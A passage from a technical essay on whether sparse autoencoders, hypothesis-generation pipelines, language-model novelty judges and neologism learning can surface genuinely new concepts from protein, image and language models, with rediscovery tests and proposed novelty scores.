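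Gaps like these raise the novelty score. Suppose 20 proteins contain a pattern and a feature finds exactly those 20, but annotators have labelled only five. Against those labels, the feature's precision is 0.25, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.4. A perfect detector of a well-known pattern would fall below the cut-off and be treated as possibly novel.

Another feature had no matching concept. It responds to positions in glycosyltransferases, enzymes that transfer sugars. In one protein, these positions lie next to binding sites recorded in Swiss-Prot, so Simon and Zou suggested that related proteins without such records have binding sites in the corresponding places. They say this needs further validation. If it is correct, biologists will learn a new fact about those proteins, but they already have the concept of a binding site.

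Protein databases have many gaps. Finding a motif by experiment is slow, and *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database contained only about 350 motifs in 2025. A more selective approach starts with features that help predict something. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) treat predictive features without a known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features that mark both known causes of heat resistance and "previously uncharacterized candidate stabilizing residues". A laboratory can test such a candidate by changing the amino acid and heating the protein.

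### Hiding the labels from the method

Because there is no answer key for unknown concepts, researchers can test a discovery method by hiding known concepts and checking whether the method finds them. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) ran three such rediscovery tests in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*.

In the first, they trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the activations of the image model DINOv3 for ImageNet photographs. They then used ADE20K, a collection of images in which people have outlined and labelled the objects, to check whether each label had a matching feature. The autoencoders never saw these labels. They divided each image into 256 patches and ranked the patches by the strength of a feature. Average precision is high if the patches with the label come first in this ranking. A class counted as covered if its best feature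 had an average precision of at least 0.3. Purity was the share of a feature's 16 strongest patches that showed the class.

| Method | Mean average precision | Classes covered | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |
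| Best sparse autoencoder | 0.389 | 57.6% | 0.788 |

The best autoencoder keeps a fixed number of features active and learns general features before specific ones. Both autoencoders did far better than the older methods on the first two measures. K-means had the highest purity, presumably because the top-ranked members of its small clusters often belonged to the right class, though each cluster covered only a fraction of that class.

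The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoders, because they had 16,384 features and principal component analysis seems to have had only 256 directions. But k-means also had 16,384 clusters and did worst, so the number of candidates cannot fully explain the results.

Even the best autoencoder missed 42% of the classes, all of which have ordinary names. When the researchers replaced DINOv3 with another image model, Perception Encoder, coverage fell to 9.2%. A list of features is therefore a very incomplete record of what the photographs contain, and what it leaves out depends heavily on the network.

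In the second test, after training on 56,300 photographs of fish, the best kind of autoencoder covered 70% of the labelled body parts, such as the head, eye and dorsal fin, in 4,600 other photographs. It recovered rare parts much less well than common ones, which is a problem for discovery because people are more likely to have overlooked something rare.

Both tests used the labels to choose the best feature for each class. A biologist who is looking for an unknown trait has no such label and can't inspect 16,384 features by hand, so the third test ranked them. Its subjects were *Heliconius* butterflies, in which natural selection has made different species look almost identical. The researchers scored how well each feature separates two kinds of butterfly:

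$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - \frac{1}{2}\right|$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images of each kind. Ignoring ties, $U/(n_1 n_2)$ is the share of pairs, with one image of each kind, in which the image of the first kind activates the feature more strongly. The selectivity is 0.9 if this happens in 95% of pairs and zero if it happens in half of them.

One of the researchers, an expert on the butterflies' wing patterns, examined the top five features for each of three pairs of mimics. The top feature for each pair was a trait that biologists already use to tell the two apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch on the forewing. For each pair, three to five of the five features were known traits. For one feature, the highest-ranked image of *Heliconius melpomene* was a mislabelled *Heliconius erato*, so here too a feature revealed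 a labelling error.

The other features in the top five, at most two per pair, could be new. They could also reflect the lighting or how collectors mounted the specimens, and the test was not designed to distinguish between these explanations. A stricter test would mix in some low-ranked features and hide the ranking from several experts.

Beattie and colleagues write that their work validates sparse autoencoders as an instrument for discovery but does not itself deliver any new biology or physics. Rediscovery tests measure how many known concepts a method finds, but they can't show what proportion of its unmatched features are real. A biologist would need to know that proportion before spending a month studying one of them.

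### Leaving out the tench

In those tests, the autoencoder lacked the labels but could still train on pictures of the things they describe. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, also removed the pictures of one class. They trained some autoencoders on DINOv3's activations for ten classes of photographs, then trained others without the tench, a freshwater fish.

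To measure how well an autoencoder represents a class, they allowed several features to be combined. A photograph counted as a tench only if all the chosen features were active on it. Each extra feature can exclude some photographs of other classes, but it can also exclude some of tench.

| Autoencoder | F1 for tench, trained with tench | F1 for tench, trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of active features | 0.98 | 0.80 |
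| Standard | 0.87 | 0.74 |

A single feature was enough for the score of 0.98. When trained without tench, the autoencoder had no such specialised feature, but a combination of features learned from other classes still found most of the tench. For the standard autoencoder, precision was 0.94 and recall 0.61, so nearly everything the features picked out was a tench, but they missed 39% of the tench. Scores for the other nine classes barely changed.

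Zhang and colleagues suggest using this as a signal for discovery. If an autoencoder represents one concept poorly while its representation of the others is unaffected, that concept may be novel. The reference set here is the autoencoder's training data. DINOv3 itself had not changed, and it could separate tench from the other classes almost perfectly.

The signal is hard to use on an unknown concept, because the researcher needs labelled photographs of tench to calculate the F1 score for tench. A low score can also have other causes. Chain saws were the hardest class to separate from the rest, and a class like that may score poorly even when the autoencoder has seen plenty of examples. Tench was the easiest, so the experiment does not show how clear the signal would be for a more typical class. Without labels, a researcher could look for groups of photographs that the autoencoder reconstructs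 unusually badly and ask an expert what they have in common.

### Mixtures and near misses

An unmatched feature may combine several familiar concepts. *ProtSAE*, by Liu, Lei and colleagues, describes this as a common problem in autoencoders for protein models. If a feature responds to four equally common and unrelated things, its precision for each is 0.25, its recall is 1 and its best F1 is 0.4. The pattern that annotators had labelled in only a quarter of the proteins has the same score, so we can't distinguish a mixture from a gap in the list by the score alone.

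A larger autoencoder can help show whether a candidate concept is a mixture of familiar ones. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) examined a text feature from an autoencoder with 4,096 features. The feature responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and questions about the robots in the *Transformers* films. They rebuilt its direction as a weighted sum of directions from an autoencoder with 131,072 features, which had separate features for these topics. If a few familiar features can rebuild a candidate, it is probably a mixture. The researcher should still check what the parts have in common, since a new concept can also be a combination of known ones.

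Other features lie close to a known concept without matching it. Zhang and colleagues searched the language model Gemma-2-2B for features that correspond to the first letter of a word. The set of words that activated the feature roughly equaled the set that began with the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", as if its concept were "b somewhere near the start". This concept is not on a list of first letters, but nobody would consider it a discovery.

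### Features from a scrambled network

An autoencoder will find features in almost any activations, including those of a network that has learned nothing. As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each set of weights in ESM-2, which destroys what the network learned in training, and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled network's activations. None of the new features matched any of the biological concepts, so the matches in the original network depended on its training.

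However, hundreds of features in the scrambled network each responded to one type of amino acid. That type is part of the input, and even a scrambled network passes on some of that information. So a feature can have a clear and consistent meaning that comes entirely from the data.

The published control covers the features that matched a known concept, but it is more important for the thousands that didn't. A researcher could compare each unmatched feature with the features of the scrambled network and discard it if a similar one appears there. The same control could be run on the language model's descriptions. If the language model could also predict the responses of scrambled features with a correlation near 0.7, the original result would mean much less.

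A candidate should also affect what the network does. Simon and Zou tested this on three features that respond to glycine, an amino acid that occurs at every third position in collagen. When they strengthened these features at one glycine, the network became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Strengthening features for glycine in general did not have this effect. The test works without a database label, but someone has to guess what should change, which is harder for an unfamiliar feature.

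### Which features return in a second run

Training starts from random numbers, so a feature that appears with one set of numbers but not another may be an accident. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed that autoencoders trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different features. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how many features recur. They trained autoencoders with 12,288 features on the image model CLIP three times and paired each feature with its closest counterpart in the other runs. In a standard autoencoder, only about 4,000 features had an average cosine similarity above 0.7 with their counterparts. A test with that threshold would exclude about two-thirds of the features before they were scored for novelty.

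The cut-off is also generous, because two directions with a similarity of 0.7 leave 51% of each other's squared length unexplained. A score based on the unexplained part would rate each direction as about half new relative to the other.

Some methods are more stable. The archetypal sparse autoencoder, which Fel and others introduced in 2025, requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), by Choi and colleagues, instead changes how the amount of each feature in an input is calculated. A standard autoencoder estimates the amounts in a single step, and errors in these estimates distort the directions it learns. Before each adjustment to the directions, ConSDL uses sparse coding, an older technique that searches for the best small set of amounts for each input separately. On CLIP, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 features passed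 the same test.

ConSDL's average similarity between runs, across four small image and language models, was 0.84 for the directions and 0.78 for the amounts. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six kinds of autoencoder, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best of the six on each measure. ConSDL also takes more computing time, and Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters.

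A method can also become more consistent by producing near-duplicate features. Without the penalty for similar directions, the average similarity on CLIP was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the full method, but 5,564 of the features were near-duplicates. Counting unmatched features without first merging duplicates may make one odd pattern look like dozens of discoveries.

Stable features also tend to be narrower. The standard autoencoder had one feature for beer bottles and related objects, while ConSDL produced separate features for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. If the list of known concepts contained only "bottle", several of these features would probably count as unmatched.

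In tests on artificial data with known features, methods that gave similar results from run to run also tended to recover the true features, with correlations of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for amounts. Recurrence is therefore good evidence that a feature is not an accident of training, but the feature may still reflect an accident of the data, such as rulers in photographs of skin cancer, because every run uses the same photographs.

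Training on different data is a better check for that. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained autoencoders on different text collections and found that between 26% and 59% of features had a counterpart in an autoencoder trained on another collection, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. They also found that about 70% of the features in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had counterparts in every larger one they trained, up to 131,072 features.

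They theorize that autoencoders learn the most common features first and add rarer ones as they grow. Consistent with this, common features were more likely to persist. A researcher who keeps only the features that recur will therefore lose many rare ones, much as the autoencoder for fish did poorly on rare body parts. Larger autoencoders should recover some of them. So should a dataset with more examples of unusual cases, if the researcher has some idea where to find them.

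## Language models: concepts nobody specified and concepts without a word

Headlines and speeches rarely come with a list of known concepts like the ones biologists have made for proteins, but they often come with an outcome, such as how many readers clicked on each headline. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that searches a collection of texts for concepts that predict the outcome and returns each one as an English phrase. Neologism learning is meant for concepts that may have no such phrase. Researchers teach a language model a new word for the concept, then ask the model what the word means.

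### How HypotheSAEs finds and names a concept

One of the collections comes from the website Upworthy, which randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. The aim is to explain why one headline in a pair got a higher click rate than the other. Movva and colleagues used about 8,800 pairs to find concepts and 1,000 to adjust the settings, and kept another 4,400 for the final test.

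In the first step, a separate network turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A sparse autoencoder then represents each embedding with a few active features out of roughly a thousand. This step does not use the clicks.

The second step selects the features that predict the outcome, using a regression that penalises large coefficients:

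$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert y - Z\theta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ is the list of outcomes for $N$ texts, $Z$ is the table of feature activations, and $\theta$ holds one coefficient per feature. A larger $\lambda$ pushes more coefficients to exactly zero. The researchers adjust it until the number of features they want, such as 20, is left. (For yes-or-no outcomes, they use the equivalent form of logistic regression.)

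In the third step, the language model GPT-4o receives ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and proposes a phrase that fits only the first ten. It makes three attempts. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then labels 200 other texts by whether each phrase fits them, and the phrase that best separates strong from weak activation becomes the feature's name.

Finally, GPT-4o-mini marks which phrases apply to each held-out text, and a new regression predicts the outcome from these marks alone. A phrase passes if its coefficient is significant after correcting for testing 20 phrases at once.

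For the headlines, 15 of the 20 phrases passed. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock did better, and those that addressed a question to the reader did worse.

### What can get lost in the naming

A feature may predict clicks well even if its name does not. Movva and colleagues measure this with the separation score $S$, the difference in average outcome between texts with and without something. If $Z$ now stands for one feature being active and $\hat Z$ for its phrase being true of a text, they prove that, for outcomes between 0 and 1,

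$$\lvert S(\hat Z) - S(Z) \rvert \;\le\; \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\, \text{recall})}{\min\big(P(\hat Z = 0),\, P(Z = 0)\big)}$$

Suppose a feature has a separation score of 0.15, its name matches it with precision and recall of 0.9, and both are absent from 95% of texts. The right-hand side is then 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.105, so the name must have a separation score of at least 0.045. If precision falls to 0.8, the right-hand side rises to 0.21, which is more than the feature's own score, and the name is no longer guaranteed to separate the texts at all. Only one of the 15 successful headline phrases had a score above 0.16 in either direction. The proof therefore shows why the method can work, but the evidence that it did comes from the test on new headlines.

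Movva and colleagues say a name may fit badly because the feature has no accurate description or because the language model failed to find one. Either way, the phrase will probably fail the final check and the concept will drop out. So although HypotheSAEs doesn't need anyone to specify concepts in advance, it tends to lose those that nobody can name.

### More findings than other methods

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome, then uses a language model to name the network's neurons. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples. The table shows how many phrases out of 20 passed the final check, and the cost of the search through the speeches.

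| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches in Congress | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

To limit cost, the researchers ran NLParam and HypoGeniC on at most 20,000 texts, which covered only part of the reviews and speeches. But all four methods used the full set of training headlines, and HypotheSAEs had its largest lead on the headlines.

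The count rewards methods that find many different things, which is useful in a search for something new. Overall accuracy can favour less interesting phrases. HypoGeniC's phrases explained slightly more of the variation in restaurant ratings (78% compared with 76%), but some of the strongest nearly restated the rating, such as one about disappointment with the overall dining experience.

The researchers also ran a rediscovery test, using Wikipedia articles and congressional bills whose topic labels they hid. The phrases from HypotheSAEs matched the hidden topics with an average F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.51 for BERTopic, the next best method. Some phrases were slightly too narrow or too broad. For example, HypotheSAEs described a topic covering roads throughout the north-eastern United States as roads in New York State.

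Peng and colleagues add that raters found the hypotheses more helpful than those from the other methods, but they give no figures. Helpfulness would be weak evidence of novelty anyway, because a researcher may find it helpful to see a familiar theory confirmed.

### Whether the findings were new

Movva and colleagues tested novelty with regressions much like those in the mug-shot study. An earlier analysis of speeches in Congress had listed 300 short phrases typical of one party or the other. A regression using only counts of these phrases distinguished a random Republican speech from a random Democratic one 61% of the time. Adding the 33 significant hypotheses that HypotheSAEs produced for the same speeches raised the figure to 74%. Of the 33, 28 remained significant after the researchers controlled for the phrase counts.

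For the headlines, the reference set was five hypotheses from an earlier study that also used a language model. These five predicted the better headline with 59% accuracy by the same measure. Adding the 15 new hypotheses raised the accuracy to 70%, and all 15 remained significant.

These are fair tests of whether the hypotheses add information, but the reference sets are small. The earlier list included "oil companies" as a phrase typical of Democrats, and the matching hypothesis was that Democrats criticise oil companies. The hypothesis is easier to interpret than the phrase, but few people who follow American politics would learn anything from it. Several other studies had examined the Upworthy headlines with dictionaries of emotional words, and Movva and colleagues compare their results with these studies only qualitatively. One study had found that negative language attracts clicks, and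 HypotheSAEs narrowed this to discomfort, embarrassment and offensive behaviour. Two of the rival methods also found that questions do badly.

A researcher could account for known findings earlier. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that the selection step works with any statistical model, so it can include variables the researcher names. If those variables were all the published findings about a dataset, the method would look for features that predict what the findings leave unexplained.

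An autoencoder's training texts also affect which patterns it can find. Movva and colleagues train a small autoencoder on the collection they are studying to get features specific to it. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead uses features from an autoencoder already trained on other text, and tests large numbers of them formally. This avoids training a new autoencoder, but the existing one may have no feature for a pattern peculiar to one collection.

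### Known and unknown concepts

HypotheSAEs appeared when other researchers were losing confidence in sparse autoencoders. Peng and colleagues describe two large evaluations from 2025 in which simpler methods performed as well as sparse autoencoders or better.

Kantamneni and others trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one set on a language model's activations and another on autoencoder features. The features gave no advantage, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Wu and others tested 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including asking a language model whether the concept was present, detected them better than autoencoder features did. For steering, which means making a model's answers show a chosen concept, prompting and further training each worked better than strengthening a feature.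 A Google DeepMind team responded to such results by giving autoencoder research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern only tasks like detection and steering, where somebody chooses the concept first and the method acts on it. An autoencoder is at a disadvantage in these tasks because its features lose some of the information in the activations. In a search like HypotheSAEs, the researcher is looking for the concept itself. A classifier needs labelled examples of a concept and a prompt needs its name, so neither can list candidates that the researcher has not thought of.

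Mistakes also do less harm in a search. A feature that misses half the headlines about surprise is a poor detector of surprise, but it can still lead a researcher to suspect that surprise matters. The researcher can then label the headlines for surprise directly, without the feature.

Their other main example is a study by Lindsey and others of how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, which suggests it had selected the rhyme in advance. Experiments that altered the features supported this. The researchers could not easily have tested for the feature without first seeing it in a list.

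The distinction explains the published results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them. The positive evidence comes mainly from two studies, and Peng and Movva led both HypotheSAEs and the paper that makes the argument. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that autoencoders have had some success on tasks with known concepts, which some researchers may consider more important. A rediscovery test checks the claim better, and it showed a modest advantage for HypotheSAEs. On the congressional bills, HypotheSAEs scored 0.67 and BERTopic 0.65.

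Even if the argument is right, it applies only to concepts that the researcher did not specify, which is the mildest sense of "unknown". It does not imply that autoencoders are good at finding concepts people lack.

### Language models as judges of novelty

Language models already name the concepts and check for them, so having one also judge whether they are new would take little extra effort. The best evidence on how well this might work comes from two studies of research ideas and scientific hypotheses, neither of which tested concepts from inside a network.

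Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic as judges of novelty, using ideas from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They counted an idea as novel if most of the paper's reviewers had praised its originality and none had disputed it, and as less novel if the reverse was true. They also included ideas from an older language model, which they assumed were less novel than the best human ones. A computer science professor who did not know the ideas' sources made judgments that matched this assumption for all 30 pairs examined, most of which the strongest judge had got wrong.

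The verdicts depended heavily on the wording of the question. One prompt told the judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. When the researchers left out the reviewers' findings, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with a generated idea fell by 52.6 percentage points, and its verdict changed for 55.8% of the pairs. Ties count as errors, so some of the fall may come from ties rather than wrong choices. But the changed verdicts show instability whether or not the researchers' labels are correct, because two different verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

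The researchers could not have predicted which judges would be unstable, either. On pairs of human ideas, the same change made a difference of only about 7 points for GPT-5.4 but 21 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Giving the judge related papers improved accuracy by at most 16 points and sometimes reduced it. In one case, a judge had correctly called an idea novel because it combined two concepts. After receiving papers on each concept separately, the judge dismissed the idea as a combination of existing concepts. Novelty scores based on what is left over after accounting for known concepts can likewise miss new combinations of them.

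Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared automatic measures with the opinions of 6,749 scientists. Each scientist rated hypotheses that language models had generated from the background and research question of the scientist's own recent paper. One of the measures was conditional perplexity, which is high if a language model finds a text hard to predict:

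$$\mathrm{PPL}(g \mid c) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(g_t \mid c,\, g_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $c$ is the background and question, and $g$ is a hypothesis of $T$ words or parts of words. If the model gives each of these a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The idea is that a new hypothesis should be harder to predict from what is already known.

Bao and colleagues took pairs of hypotheses rated by the same scientist and checked whether each measure picked the one the scientist considered more novel. Perplexity and measures based on shared word sequences or distance in meaning all performed close to chance. A language model with access to the literature picked the right hypothesis 43% of the time. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings reached 69% for new pairs in biology and 64% in social science, so the ratings were not just noise.

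A further difficulty is that a judge of network concepts would be given only a description. If a language model has described a strange feature in familiar words, the judge may well rate it as familiar, while an awkward description of an ordinary feature would have high perplexity. Before relying on a judge, researchers could test it on concepts whose novelty they already know, using several prompts for each, since verdicts that changed with the prompt would be of little use.

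### Teaching a model a new word

HypotheSAEs and the novelty judges both need an English phrase for each concept. Hewitt argues in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that existing human languages are inadequate for the concepts language models learn, and that people will need new words to talk about them. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) was the first detailed test of this idea.

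A language model stores each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called its embedding. To teach the model a neologism, the researchers add one new entry to its vocabulary and initially give it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single". They then train the model on examples that pair a question and a request, such as "Give me a ~short answer", with an answer that shows the concept. Here "~short" stands for the new word. Training changes only the new word's embedding, so the word can only elicit behavior the model was already capable of.

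Each training question has a chosen answer $y_c$, which shows the concept, and a rejected answer $y_r$, which is typical of the model's normal behaviour. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_c) - r(y_r)\,]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y_c)\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(y)$ measures how much more probable an answer $y$ to the request $x$ has become since training began, $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The first term rewards the model for favouring the chosen answer over the rejected one, and the second for making the chosen answer more probable. (The published formula adds the starting model's preference where the standard method subtracts it, which is probably a misprint.)

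Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven simple concepts in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model. They used 700 questions with three answers each, and tested the words on 100 other questions. They scored each word by the share of the gap it closed between the model's normal behaviour and the training answers. For example, the model normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 7 would close 35.9 sentences of the 41.7-sentence gap, or 86%.

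The new words closed 92% of the gap on average. For four of five more specific concepts, such as islands and related things, they worked about as well as a written instruction.

### Asking the model what the word means

The model is never given a definition of the new word, but it can often produce one. The researchers asked it for synonyms and asked it 12 open questions, such as what kind of answers the word describes. For the word trained on wrong answers, one reply described such answers as "like a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question". A larger model then condensed the replies into one description.

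A fluent description could still be wrong, so the researchers ran what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the request with the description and measured whether the model's answers changed in the same way. The table gives the share of the gap each version closed.

| Concept | New word | Full description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
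| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Some synonyms worked although they made little sense to people. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an early experiment, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on single-sentence answers. The researchers assumed this was a mistake, but when they asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked in a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Other machine-only synonyms include "unrivaled", which closed 25% of the gap for flattery, and "tiny", which closed 24% for wrong answers.

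Some of these are less mysterious than "lack". The word for flattery started from the embedding of "single", and the model's synonyms for it included "unique" and "unmatched". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". The model may partly have been giving synonyms for these starting words. A request for a precise answer might also lead a person to write less. Trying random adjectives in the same request would show how much of the effect is specific to the synonyms.

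### What the best description fails to reproduce

Hewitt and colleagues designed plug-in evaluation to check descriptions, but it could also measure whether a concept can be put into existing words. If $G$ is the share of the gap that a word or description closes, a novelty score for concept $c$ would be

$$\text{novelty}(c) = 1 - \frac{\max_{d} G(d)}{G(\text{new word})}$$

where $d$ ranges over all the plain descriptions anyone has tried, and negative results count as zero. The reference set is what people can say in ordinary language. For refusal, the full description closed 76% of the gap and the new word 95%, so the score is 0.20. For flattery it is 0.03, and for single-sentence answers it is zero.

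The highest score, 0.69, goes to frequent use of the word "like". This is clearly wrong, since anyone who saw the answers could describe the concept in a few words. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have responded to how often "like" appeared in the replies, rather than to a description of that behaviour. A poor description and a truly new concept have the same effect on the score, and we know that the description caused the high score here only because the researchers chose the concept themselves.

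The score is therefore an upper limit, and it can only fall as people try more descriptions. Researchers could ask for descriptions from several language models and from people who have been shown the answers. As with cropped photographs, they should choose the description using one set of questions and calculate the score on another. They would also have to limit the length of the descriptions, because a long enough one could include examples. A concept that still scored 0.5 would be more interesting if familiar concepts of similar complexity had scored close to zero.

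A description may also be accurate but too hard for the model to follow. When Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of a concept in the prompt instead of training a word, Gemini-2.5-Pro did well and Gemma did much worse. A description that fails in a small model is worth trying in a larger one before concluding that the words are inadequate.

The score can also be too low, because two answers can get the same mark for different reasons. The description of wrong answers closed more of the gap than the new word did, but it included instructions to reply with things like random strings of characters. Such replies are certainly wrong, whether or not the new word produces them. Counting sentences would also miss a difference that Hewitt noticed. When he asked Gemma outright for a single-sentence answer, the reply did not have the terse tone that both "lack" and the new word produced.

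A description that works in the model may also mean nothing to people. "Lack" is an extreme example, even though the concept behind it, brevity, is familiar. Researchers could test whether people understand a description by asking them to use it to pick out the answers that the new word produced.

All seven concepts were ones people already had, so they can test the score but can't show that it finds anything new. For future work, Hewitt and colleagues suggest training new words on sequences that look meaningless to people but can pass a trait from one model to another of the same family. These sequences are better candidates, and features that match no known label would be another source of examples. But Hewitt warns that nobody yet knows when a model can describe what it has learned, and it may be less able to do so for concepts not closely tied to particular words.

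One concept in the study does come from a model's probabilities. The researchers trained a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer, together with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers. The probability concept is easy to define, but what such answers look like is hard to describe. When the researchers asked for such answers with the new word, 67% of the answers qualified, compared with 28% when they put examples in the prompt.

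Brevity, an ordinary concept, accounts for much of this. When the researchers asked for short answers instead, 52% qualified with examples in the prompt and 72% with the trained word for "short", more than with the word for the concept itself. Some of the training answers for "short" were also ones that Gemini preferred, which may have raised the 72%. But brevity does not seem to explain everything. When the researchers asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers, only 4% were short, but 24% were more probable than the reference, compared with 11% when they used examples.
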